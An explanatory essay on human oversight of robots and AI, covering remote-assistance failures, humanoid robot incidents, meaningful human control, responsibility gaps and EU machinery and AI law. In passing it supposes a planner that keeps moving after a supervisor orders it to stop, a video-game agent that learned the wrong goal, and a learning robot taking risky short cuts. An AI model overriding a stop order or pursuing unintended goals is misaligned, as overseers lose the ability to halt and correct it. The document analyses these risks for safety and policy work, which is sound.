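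A wrong answer from a remote assistant can be worse than a late one. Markey's report and TechDefused both describe a case in Austin, Texas, in which a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect input. The car could have rejected the advice, but it still made the mistake. Remote help also depends on the car's software detecting that it needs help. In Tempe, the software would have had to request help with Herzberg while it was still failing to predict that she would cross.

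Remote assistance works best when the vehicle handles whatever needs a response within seconds and people handle what can wait. This is a form of human control, but it offers little protection against a sudden error that the vehicle doesn't detect.

### The humanoids that kicked and thrashed

Videos of humanoid robots hitting people or flailing on the ground spread widely in 2026. The known facts suggest simpler causes than the one often raised in comments, that the robots were turning on their makers.

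In August a humanoid robot lay on its back at the World Robot Conference in Beijing and kept moving its legs after its remote control stopped working, according to *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti* from the Italian news agency Adnkronos. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) describes several engineers who tried to hold it down and seemed unable to switch it off immediately. The reported cause is a lost connection, which no published investigation has confirmed. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) concludes from the available reports that this was a technical malfunction and not independent action.

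A failed link would explain why the remote didn't work, but not why the robot kept moving. Ding and colleagues' humanoid had to stand still if it lost its connection. Cutting the power couldn't have made this robot fall, since it was already on the floor, but it was lying on its back and kicking, so a switch there would have been hard to reach. A second remote with its own radio link to the power supply would have been more useful.

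Another robot at the conference ran too fast during a test, couldn't stop or turn, and crashed into a barrier. The barrier worked without anyone having to react.

In June, a humanoid performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, in north-western China, kicked a boy in the abdomen. He wasn't seriously hurt. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* (2026) records that there were no clear barriers and that nobody has established the exact cause. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) reports that his mother complained that the staff were slow to react. Faster staff could hardly have stopped a kick that was already under way, but they could have kept the children farther back beforehand.

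In September, an engineer in Shaoxing, in eastern China, started a humanoid robot's program, and a few seconds later its foot knocked the remote control out of his hand, according to adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026). He dodged another movement, picked up the remote and moved away. The robot ended with what looked like a martial-arts bow, which suggests that it was continuing its routine. The man was not hurt, according to Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), which cites Reuters. For a moment, the only person supervising the robot could not stop it, because he had been holding the remote within reach of its legs.

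Adevărul also describes a humanoid in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, that was pushed by a customer, then moved towards them and made kicking movements. This looks more like retaliation, but the robot may have followed a programmed response to contact, or someone may have steered it remotely, and a video can't show which. At a kickboxing competition in Beijing in August, people operated the robots with remote controllers, according to a Reuters video script in Atlas News' *D010-CHINA MUNDIAL JUEGOS ROBOTS* (2026). A viewer who saw only the ring might have thought the robots were fighting by themselves.

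In a few incidents, robots made movements that nobody had planned. At a university in Xi'an in April, a robot left its dance routine and pulled a student into a hug. Its supplier said radio interference from drones may have caused it. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*, quotes the researcher Gao Huan, who thought faulty motion control or too few safeguards were more likely causes than "independent awareness". He thought it was more important to ask why the robot could still reach a person after it began behaving abnormally.

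That question applies to nearly all of these cases. A robot that performs a fixed kick is quite predictable, and anyone who knows the routine can measure how far its foot will reach. The videos are good evidence that organisers let people stand too close and had poor ways of stopping the machines, but not that robots choose their own goals. They also provide little evidence about learned policies, since few of the reports establish whether or how learning contributed to the movement.

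### The moral crumple zone

After such accidents, the person with the remote is easy to blame. Elish calls an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and the company behind it.

In November 2025, a humanoid robot at a science museum in the Chinese city of Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. A museum official blamed the operator, who "did not properly judge the safe distance", according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026). According to the magazine China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), he was still in training, and the site had no barriers or guard. The family asked for his training records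 and received none. He was steering the robot, so he had some control, but his employer and the museum had let a trainee work with a kicking robot near a kindergarten class. The parties settled in August 2026, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿* (2026).

The Tempe crash also partly fits Elish's idea, which applies when an operator's blame is out of proportion to her control, even if she is also at fault. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the supervisor with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She was at fault for not watching the road, but she hadn't chosen the one-second delay, disabled Volvo's automatic braking or decided that one person per car was enough.

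Companies can change the conditions that make human supervisors fail, so it goes too far to conclude, as some people do, that human oversight of robots is a fiction that mainly gives companies someone to blame. After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in each car, monitored its drivers' attention, removed the one-second delay and let Volvo's emergency braking work alongside its own software. The manager of an amusement park told China Newsweek that every robot show there has both an operator and a safety officer. The staff clear the crowd before any large movement, and the robots may not make big, fast movements while they interact with children. He said that such measures depend entirely on self-discipline, since the industry has no common standard.

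A supervisor needs enough time to step in, so her job should be limited to decisions she can make in the seconds or minutes available. Dangers that develop faster need a barrier or an enforced limit. She also needs to see what the robot is about to do, and to have a stop control that works from a safe distance and halts the robot if the link breaks. Her employer has to let her use it without punishing her for the delay.

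Keeping her attentive is harder. The firm can give her shorter shifts and fewer robots, and it can rehearse failures so that she doesn't see her first one after a year without any. Airports do something similar with X-ray screeners, by inserting images of fake weapons among those of real bags. These measures can't make a person respond in a tenth of a second. The firm should therefore decide in advance which accidents it expects her to prevent, and it shouldn't rely on her to stop an arm that swings trays onto a hob at 1 m/s.

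## When is human control meaningful, and who answers when it fails?

The catering firm could say that its robot is under human control because someone switched it on and someone is watching, even though the arm moves too fast for the canteen supervisor to stop it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted to rule out such claims, so they asked for "meaningful human control". Philosophers have since developed the phrase into a theory that also covers other robots and bears on who should be held responsible for the trays on the stove.

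### A phrase from the weapons debate

Article 36, a British campaign group, called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes explained the demand in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for diplomats in Geneva. The demand rests on two premises. The first is that people broadly reject the idea of a machine using force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's signal, without understanding the situation, doesn't really control the weapon.

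Roff and Moyes deliberately left the word "meaningful" open because governments still had to agree on its meaning, but they listed what gives people more control over any technology. It should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users should know what they want from it, how it works and where they are using it. Someone or something must be able to intervene in time, and people must expect to answer for the results. Because another system can intervene, software that keeps the robot's arm off the hob adds to the firm's control even though nobody presses a button.

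### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, took their definition of such control from an older debate about when people are responsible for their actions. They drew on the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that responsibility requires "guidance control". On their view, people can be responsible for an action even if earlier causes fully explain it, provided the process that led to it meets two requirements.

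Guidance control requires that the process leading to a person's action respond to reasons. In a broad enough range of situations, a person acting through that process would recognise a strong reason to act differently and would do so. A man with severe agoraphobia may see that he ought to go out and help someone lying in the street, yet stay indoors. He lacks guidance control because his phobia would keep him inside however good the reason to leave.

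The process must also be the person's own, meaning that she has taken responsibility for it. A woman who decides an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she knowingly relied on it. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons but doesn't meet this condition, because the reasons are somebody else's.

Guidance control depends on how the process would have responded if the reasons had been different. Unlike control in Dennett's sense, it doesn't require that anyone could have steered the outcome at the last moment. This makes it attractive for robots, which often act too fast for anyone to steer.

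### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a robot as part of the process through which people act. They turn Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements into conditions for a whole arrangement of people, machines and rules.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would be different if either were different. A good record doesn't prove that a system meets this condition. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies well, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Similarly, the canteen robot may have kept trays off the hob for a month only because the rack was never full.

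Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs, runs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that other people may rightly hold them responsible for it. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it hits someone, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink when he knew he would drive.

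The canteen robot could meet either condition and fail the other. Suppose the firm's manager knows from the test reports that the robot often ignores the word "not", accepts that she will have to answer for any accident, and still runs it beside a lit stove. This meets the tracing condition, because she understands the robot and accepts responsibility, but it fails the tracking condition, because the robot doesn't respond to her reason for keeping trays off the stove.

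Suppose that another robot responds well to heat, to guests and to the firm's rules. The developer's engineers know in which kitchens it would stop doing so, but they assume that each customer will check. The customer's manager accepts responsibility, but believes that the robot works anywhere. Tracking succeeds here, but tracing fails because no single person both understands the robot's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern in an army whose programmers know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while the commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon.

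I expect the second robot to be safer at first because it behaves well, but nobody can notice when a change to the kitchen makes it dangerous. With the first robot, an injured guest has someone to blame, but there is little to prevent the injury.

The two conditions also determine where and when people can exercise control. Some critics of autonomous weapons say a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others think it is enough for commanders to follow proper planning procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control from far away and well in advance, but only if the planners really understand the machine, which a procedure alone doesn't ensure. They also count changes to the machine's surroundings as a form of control. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has its own lane, and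 so may a canteen robot if its owner has fenced off the stove.

### Four properties to design for

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an engineer to implement, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that a system of people and AI should have.

The system should have an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it ought to operate, and it should stay within that domain. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which automated driving can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also specify what the system ought to do, since a system, like a hammer that can be used as a weapon, may be able to do things it shouldn't. The canteen robot may be able to carry knives through a crowded room, but the firm may decide that it ought not to.

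The people and the machine should also have appropriate and compatible representations. When the planner's screen shows "put the trays on the counter", "the counter" should refer to the same surface for both the supervisor and the planner.

A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Uber's arrangements in Tempe did not meet this standard, because the supervisor had no say over the company decisions that made a crash more likely.

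Finally, there should be explicit links between the machine's actions and those of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. In the canteen, a record could show who approved running this version of the robot near the stove.

The researchers, from engineering, philosophy and design, identified these properties through structured brainstorming and illustrated them with an imagined automated car and an imagined hiring system. They didn't compare systems that have the properties with systems that lack them. The list is still useful because each item gives a firm something to check. Of these properties, firms have the most reason to neglect the match between responsibility and authority.

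### Oversight before the robot acts

Some harm shows only across many actions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine a software agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The research leader cares a lot about supervising students, yet no single refusal would have alerted her to the pattern.

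The canteen robot could do something similar. If it always clears the nearest table first, the tables by the door may stay dirty longest, and those may be the ones that wheelchair users can reach. A supervisor who approved every movement might never object, because each choice is sensible on its own.

Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which concern the action at hand, from distal reasons, such as plans, values and the duties of a job. Checking every action defeats the purpose of delegating the work, and reviewing totals afterwards may come too late. They therefore want the person in charge to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda states the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, what the agent should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand over to a person. Afterwards, the person in charge inspects what happened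 and revises the agenda.

This requires an agenda that keeps reasons and exceptions visible, records that a person can read, and changes that take effect quickly. If a high-risk system can't provide these, Baum and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it yet. The person in charge also has to answer for the agenda, which means she owes the people affected an explanation even if she isn't to blame.

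The proposal deals well with Wiener's problem of control that comes too late, because the person exercises much of it beforehand. It suits a robot less well than a mail agent in one respect, because the firm can't wait for someone to be burned before revising the agenda, whereas the research leader can apologise to her students and revise hers after a bad week. Writing an agenda also doesn't ensure that a robot follows it. Baum and colleagues recognise this and combine the agenda with technical restrictions on what the agent can do, so the rule about the stove belongs both in the agenda and in an enforced limit.

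### Matthias's responsibility gap

Even a careful firm may have an accident. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, then at the computing centre of the University of Kassel, asked who is responsible if a learning robot hurts someone. In *The responsibility gap* he imagines an improved version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that can adjust the way it walks. It discovers that galloping saves battery power, and while galloping round the flat it runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias's argument goes roughly like this:

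1. We can fairly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose another action.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual says what the machine will do. If it does that, the operator answers for the consequences, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer does.
3. A machine that learns at work changes the rules by which it acts, in response to surroundings that its manufacturer doesn't control. Nobody can read off what its neural network has learned, and learning by trial and error makes some errors unavoidable.
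4. Operators often can't supervise such a machine, because it is faster or better informed than they are, or because supervision would cost too much.
5. So for a growing class of machine actions, neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control to be fairly held responsible.

Matthias illustrates the role of the manual with a candle. The candle's owner is responsible if she uses it properly and burns the house down, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. The robot dog's manufacturer couldn't have written in the manual that the dog would gallop. Matthias also thinks society can't do without learning machines, because fixed programs can't cope with tasks such as traffic control or planetary exploration, so it has to deal with the responsibility gap.

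In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to war. He argued that nobody can fairly answer for an autonomous weapon's crimes, because programmers can't predict what it will choose, commanders don't control it and the machine can't suffer punishment. He concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

Matthias's argument fits some robots better than others. The canteen robot's policy is frozen, so it doesn't change its own rules at work, but the developer still can't read what it has learned. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, distinguish control over what a system can do from understanding how it reaches its decisions. Freezing a policy preserves much of that control, but it doesn't explain any of the robot's movements.

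The weakest step in Matthias's argument is in a footnote. He grants that manufacturers can predict a learning machine statistically, but argues that this doesn't help to settle who is responsible. Even if 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance, he says, a lift may still make an error. Such a figure doesn't show which lift will fail, but blame doesn't require that kind of knowledge. We blame a drunk driver because he knowingly raised the risk, even though he doesn't know whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone. Similarly, a manager who knows that her robot puts trays on the hob about once in 300 lunches has foreseen that kind of accident well enough to do something about it.

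### Blame for taking the risk

This suggests a reply to Matthias, that using an unpredictable machine is itself a choice. Miller (2025) argues that if politicians or commanders know, or should know, that a weapon is unpredictable and use it anyway, they are morally responsible for unjust harm that results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who also knew share that responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, say much the same about a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. Johnson similarly holds that makers and users of learning programs take a risk.

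Sparrow had anticipated this reply. Armies hold an officer responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place, because he accepted that risk when he gave the order to fire. Sparrow objects that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, chooses its own targets. He compares it with a child soldier, who is independent enough that the commander doesn't control him, but not mature enough to bear the blame.

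However, Sparrow has in mind future machines that act on something like their own beliefs, desires and values. He concedes that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that people can't always predict it, the comparison with artillery may be close enough. The canteen robot is autonomous only in the engineer's sense, so his objection doesn't defeat the reply for robots like that.

It still doesn't cover every case. Researchers trained a video-game program to fetch a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead. They might not have suspected anything if they had never moved the coin. A developer in that position knows only that learned policies sometimes do surprising things. That is a reason to test widely, but once she has tested as widely as we could reasonably ask, it is hard to see what she did wrong.

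It is also unclear what the blame is for. Suppose two catering firms run the same robot beside the same kind of stove after the same inadequate tests, and only one has a fire. They took the same risk, so on this reply they seem equally blameworthy, but most of us would blame the firm with the fire more. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. It also arises with drunk drivers, so it isn't a special objection to blaming people for what robots do.

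### Is anything missing when nobody is to blame?

That leaves accidents for which nobody deserves blame. The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp hold that even these don't create a responsibility gap, because the idea of such a gap is incoherent. They reason that if someone was at fault, perhaps a designer or regulator far from the accident, there is somebody to blame. If nobody was at fault, blame isn't called for, so its absence leaves no gap.

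They think the real problem is a control gap, which exists when a machine poses a greater risk of harm than is morally acceptable. Baum and colleagues describe it the same way and say the task is to build systems with an acceptable level of risk, not to find someone to blame.

Suppose we could accept one dangerous mistake with a stove in 10,000 lunches, and the canteen robot makes one in 300. Its risk is about 33 times too high, whether or not an accident has happened and whoever might be to blame for one. If a barrier brings the rate below one in 10,000, the control gap closes, although a guest may still get hurt through nobody's fault. I find this a better guide for engineers than Matthias's argument, because it gives them a specific risk to reduce.

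But someone has to decide what is acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a related view from Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare robots to bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and we accept this if people took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept robots on similar terms, provided that the risk to each person is as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that we know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but that its meaning for learning machines is what is in dispute. They also worry that "technically feasible" leaves the decision to engineers, and note that courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying on doctors' opinions alone.

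The dilemma also covers only one accident at a time. Each excuse may be valid, but staff have little reason to be careful in a company where everyone always has a valid excuse. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could answer that whoever set the company up that way is to blame. This seems right if somebody did, but organisations often end up that way without anyone planning it.

### Four gaps and many hands

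An injured guest may want more than someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility that can be missing. The table applies them to the canteen.

| Gap | What is missing | In the canteen |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone we can fairly blame for a wrong | The trays catch fire, and everyone involved has a valid excuse |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain an action to the people it affects | A guest asks why the robot took her full plate, and nobody knows |
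| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | A town hall runs the canteen, but only a private supplier knows how the robot ranks the tables |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm and are able to do so | The engineers work on speed and assume that someone else is thinking about burns |

Matthias's argument concerns only culpability, and so does the dilemma. A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. A detailed record of the robot's decisions would help the supervisor explain what happened to the plate, but if she can read it only afterwards, it doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the accident. Rules that make a company pay for damage without proof of fault can compensate the guest. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that if lawmakers stop there, they may distract from preventing the next accident, especially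 when the company can easily afford the payments.

They also deny that machine learning created the culpability gap. Political theorists had already found the problem of many hands, which also arose with the Therac-25, in government offices and companies. Often no single person there has enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame. An automated car can involve a driver, a carmaker, several software firms, other drivers whose trips supplied data, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and issue licences.

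In the canteen, the kitchen manager may have bought a rack that is slightly too small. The developer never tested a case where the nearest clear surface was a hob. The firm put off buying a fence, and the supervisor was answering a guest's question. Each of them can truthfully say that the trays wouldn't have caught fire without the others' lapses. Each lapse is minor, and it would be unfair to blame any one party for the whole fire.

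This gets worse if the robot keeps learning at work. Porter and colleagues point out that engineers may struggle to tell a design error from a learning error. Two robots that left the factory identical may behave differently after a year in different canteens. The developer can then blame what the robot learned from the firm's staff, and the firm can blame the design.

Miller argues that people can be jointly responsible, each with a share. This avoids concluding that nobody is responsible, but it doesn't settle how large each share is. The tracing condition is more practical because the firm can meet it before anything goes wrong, by making sure one person understands the whole arrangement and accepts responsibility for it. She needs the authority to delay the launch or buy the fence. Without it, she would be another of Elish's moral crumple zones, chosen in advance to take the blame.

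Authority within a firm doesn't help much if the firm itself can ignore the rules. Matthias now emphasizes this problem. He says closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule" (Irish Times, 2023).

### Should the robot reason about right and wrong?

Some researchers would build moral reasoning into the machine so that it keeps its behaviour within moral limits as it learns. Van de Poel (2023) argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that this could leave people with less control. Learning systems have unintended consequences partly because designers can't know everything that may happen, and partly because some of it depends on future events and choices. Moral reasoning removes neither cause, and it makes the system more complex. Complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another are more vulnerable to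 unexpected events.

Suppose the supervisor tells the robot to stop, but it keeps driving because its planner calculates that stopping there would block a guest's way to the door. The planner may be right about the guest, but the supervisor can no longer stop the robot whenever she judges it necessary, including when the planner is wrong.

Van de Poel also wrote that artificial moral intelligence was still very far off. Planners have improved a lot since then. In the *LEASH* tests, planners caused much less harm once they had a written safety policy and a second model that could block actions. So reasoning about harm can help prevent it. But the second model could only block actions, not overrule a person's order to stop, and van de Poel's argument is a good reason for developers to keep that limit.

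Van de Poel proposes a set of "meta-values", which govern how a system may change, whatever other values it serves. They include reversibility, adaptability, transparency and accountability. People would be able to undo changes in a learning robot and find out how and why they happened. Developers would have to build these features in so that learning could never remove them. He doesn't expect them to prevent all harm.

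He also wants designers to leave people room to intervene and to use a system in ways its designers didn't plan. People can misuse that room, and he would keep the switch that forces a chain saw's user to hold it with both hands. For the canteen robot, I would let staff change the order of the tables, but not the limit that protects the space above the hob.

### Whose reasons, and how much tracking?

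The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the *relevant* human reasons, without specifying whose reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include those of designers, users and legislators, among others. They suggest that an automated car should follow the traffic rules and some of the unwritten customs of the road, but possibly not its driver's private interpretation of them. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, and it does what she wants, they consider the weapon to be under her control.

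In the canteen, the firm wants tables cleared quickly and a guest wants to finish her soup. A robot that takes away half-full bowls tracks the firm's reasons but not the guest's. Whether it passes the test depends on whose reasons matter, which is a moral judgement outside the theory.

According to Baum and colleagues, Veluwenkamp has argued that a system should track reasons that really count in favour of an action, not just whatever motivates the person in charge. But he sees a difficulty. Some of these reasons, such as the reason not to burn guests, may hold for everybody, so tracking them doesn't show whose control the robot is under or who should answer for it. Baum and colleagues reply that reasons attach to people through their roles. The supervisor has her own duty to the guests because she is the supervisor. This works where someone has such a role, but it gives the guest no say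 in what that role includes.

Measuring tracking is difficult as well. For a single reason, we could compare how often the robot does something when the reason favours it and when the reason counts against it:

T = P(action | reason for) − P(action | reason against)

A robot that always responds correctly scores 1, and one that ignores the reason scores 0. In Srivastava and Aqlan's matched tests, OpenVLA scored 81/92 − 76/92, or about 0.05, for prohibitions, so it hardly tracked them.

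Such a score depends on the situations in the test. The classifier that looked for snow would score close to 1 if every wolf in the test stood in snow and no husky did. Tracking concerns what a system would do in a great variety of situations, too many to test. Some reasons are also hard to switch on and off, such as respect for a guest who is eating alone. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues leave open how a machine should recognise a moral reason and whether every AI system needs to be morally sensitive.

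There is also no general answer to how high the score should be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that the threshold must be reasonable for the purpose, and that a robot in healthcare should respond more reliably to signs of distress than one in a shop. The catering firm can at least measure how the robot responds to reasons that would lead to injury if ignored. With the rack full and the hob switched off, it could count how many trays the robot puts on the hob when it is marked as hot, and then when it is marked as safe.

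## What does the law demand of people who make and use learning robots?

The catering firm can't decide entirely for itself how reliably its robot must keep trays off a hot hob. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation governs how manufacturers build such a robot, the AI Act adds duties for risky uses of AI, and the Product Liability Directive determines who pays if the robot hurts someone. All three place duties on people and companies, never on the robot. Many of these duties don't apply yet, and lawmakers postponed some of them in July 2026.

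| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive, for products sold or first used after that day |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical robots, and (at the latest) new AI requirements for machinery |

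### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It covers the canteen robot but not cars, weapons or machines specially built for the military or the police. A manufacturer has to remove hazards through design where possible, then add protective measures against those that remain, and finally warn users about any risks that are left.

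The regulation adds three requirements for the control systems of machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". These control systems must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. They must allow data about the safety decisions of software-based safety systems to be recorded and kept available for a year. They must also let people correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

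The manufacturer also has to prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while it is learning. The canteen robot may therefore learn a better way to hold a cup, but not to move into the space above the hob. An instructed limit would meet this requirement only weakly, so the manufacturer needs an enforced one.

A movement space is easier to define than a task. If a robot that serves drinks hands hot tea to a four-year-old, it stays within its movement space and arguably within its task. The general duty to reduce risks still applies, but the manufacturer can only reduce risks it has thought of.

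Several other requirements deal with failures that have already happened. A lost wireless connection must not create a hazard, as it reportedly did with the robot that lay kicking on the floor in Beijing. Emergency stops may only back up other protection. Designers should avoid monitoring that demands long concentration, so a manufacturer that relied on the canteen supervisor to watch the robot all day would struggle to meet this rule. Where relevant, the machine should also tell operators what it is about to do and why.

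The regulation is unclear in two places. First, it never defines "self-evolving". A robot that keeps learning at work clearly qualifies, but one with a frozen policy doesn't evolve after the sale, even though nobody wrote its behaviour by hand. On a narrow reading, the three extra requirements don't apply to a robot with a frozen policy, so a developer could avoid them by switching off learning. Second, the regulation accepts that the state of the art may not allow a manufacturer to meet every safety objective. The manufacturer must then come as close as possible, but people can disagree about what is possible when the technology changes every few months.

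### What an outside assessor examines

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an independent body must assess. Two of them concern machine learning: safety components with self-evolving behaviour, and machines with such systems built in, where the requirement applies "in respect only of those systems".

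Suppose the canteen robot has a person detector that keeps learning and triggers the stop. An outside body has to assess that detector, but it doesn't have to assess the VLA that decides how to carry the soup, because the VLA is meant to clear tables, not to protect anyone. Assessing only the detector may be enough to prevent collisions, but not to deal with hazards that only the VLA can recognise, such as peanuts.

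The duty to keep records has a similar gap. It covers the decisions of safety systems. If the VLA swings a tray onto the hob and no safety system reacts, the log may show only that nothing triggered a stop.

The catering firm can take on the manufacturer's duties by changing the robot. The regulation calls a change a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require certain protective measures, such as a new guard that involves work on the safety control system. Whoever makes such a change counts as the manufacturer of the modified robot. If the firm fine-tunes the robot on new cups through a service the developer offers, the developer planned for that change. If the firm trains it to carry pans of boiling oil and has to wire in a new guard, the firm has probably become a manufacturer.

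### The AI Act, and why it mostly passes robots by

The AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, in the engineer's sense, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", but it doesn't have to. A frozen policy is therefore an AI system, and the missing definition in the Machinery Regulation doesn't affect this classification.

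Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, disregard its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Developers must also make overseers aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But a developer could provide everything Article 14 lists for a robot arm that moves too fast for anyone to react and stop it.

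These duties were due to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery from August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk rules apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must cover human oversight, risk management, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents, and apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices stay under the Act itself, so a surgical robot and a canteen robot will be regulated under different laws.

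The lawmakers reasoned that two overlapping sets of rules would burden manufacturers without making anyone safer. The proposal came at short notice and long remained contentious, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, points out that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. For more than eighteen months after January 2027, manufacturers will be subject to the Machinery Regulation's terms for self-evolving machines, but not to a detailed duty of human oversight like the one in Article 14 of the AI Act.

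Even then, many robots may not count as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product needs an outside assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, that mostly means safety functions that learn. The Omnibus adds that AI meant only for automation or convenience has no safety function. The VLA that clears tables could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, although the new definition of a safety component still includes components whose failure endangers people. Manufacturers and authorities will probably disagree about which part of that definition applies.

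### Who pays

Safety rules apply before an accident, and liability rules determine who compensates the victim afterwards. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, replaces one from 1985. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

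The old directive was written for products that are finished when they leave the factory. A manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. This would have been a strong defence for the maker of a robot that learned its faulty behaviour after that point.

The new directive closes most of that route. It counts software as a product and requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer can't rely on the robot's state at the time of sale if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This is close to Johnson's view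 that whoever releases a learning program takes on the risk, though the directive makes the manufacturer pay compensation rather than assigning blame.

Manufacturers still have an important defence. In most cases they aren't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. The test is what anyone could have known, so a developer can't plead that its own engineers hadn't read the research. Member states may restrict this defence.

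### The soup and the short cut

Suppose the firm buys a new robot in March 2027, and this one keeps learning at work. At first it carries soup around the edge of the room. Over the summer it learns that cutting between the tables is faster. In October it brushes past a chair, and the soup scalds a guest's arm.

The national authority can ask for the safety records and the versions of the safety software, which the manufacturer has to keep traceable for five years. It will want to know whether the gap between the tables lay inside the robot's defined movement space. If it didn't, the control system did not comply with the regulation. If it did, the authority will then ask whether the developer's risk assessment considered short cuts. The assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable as part of the machine's *intended* evolution, and a robot rewarded for speed will foreseeably look for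 faster routes.

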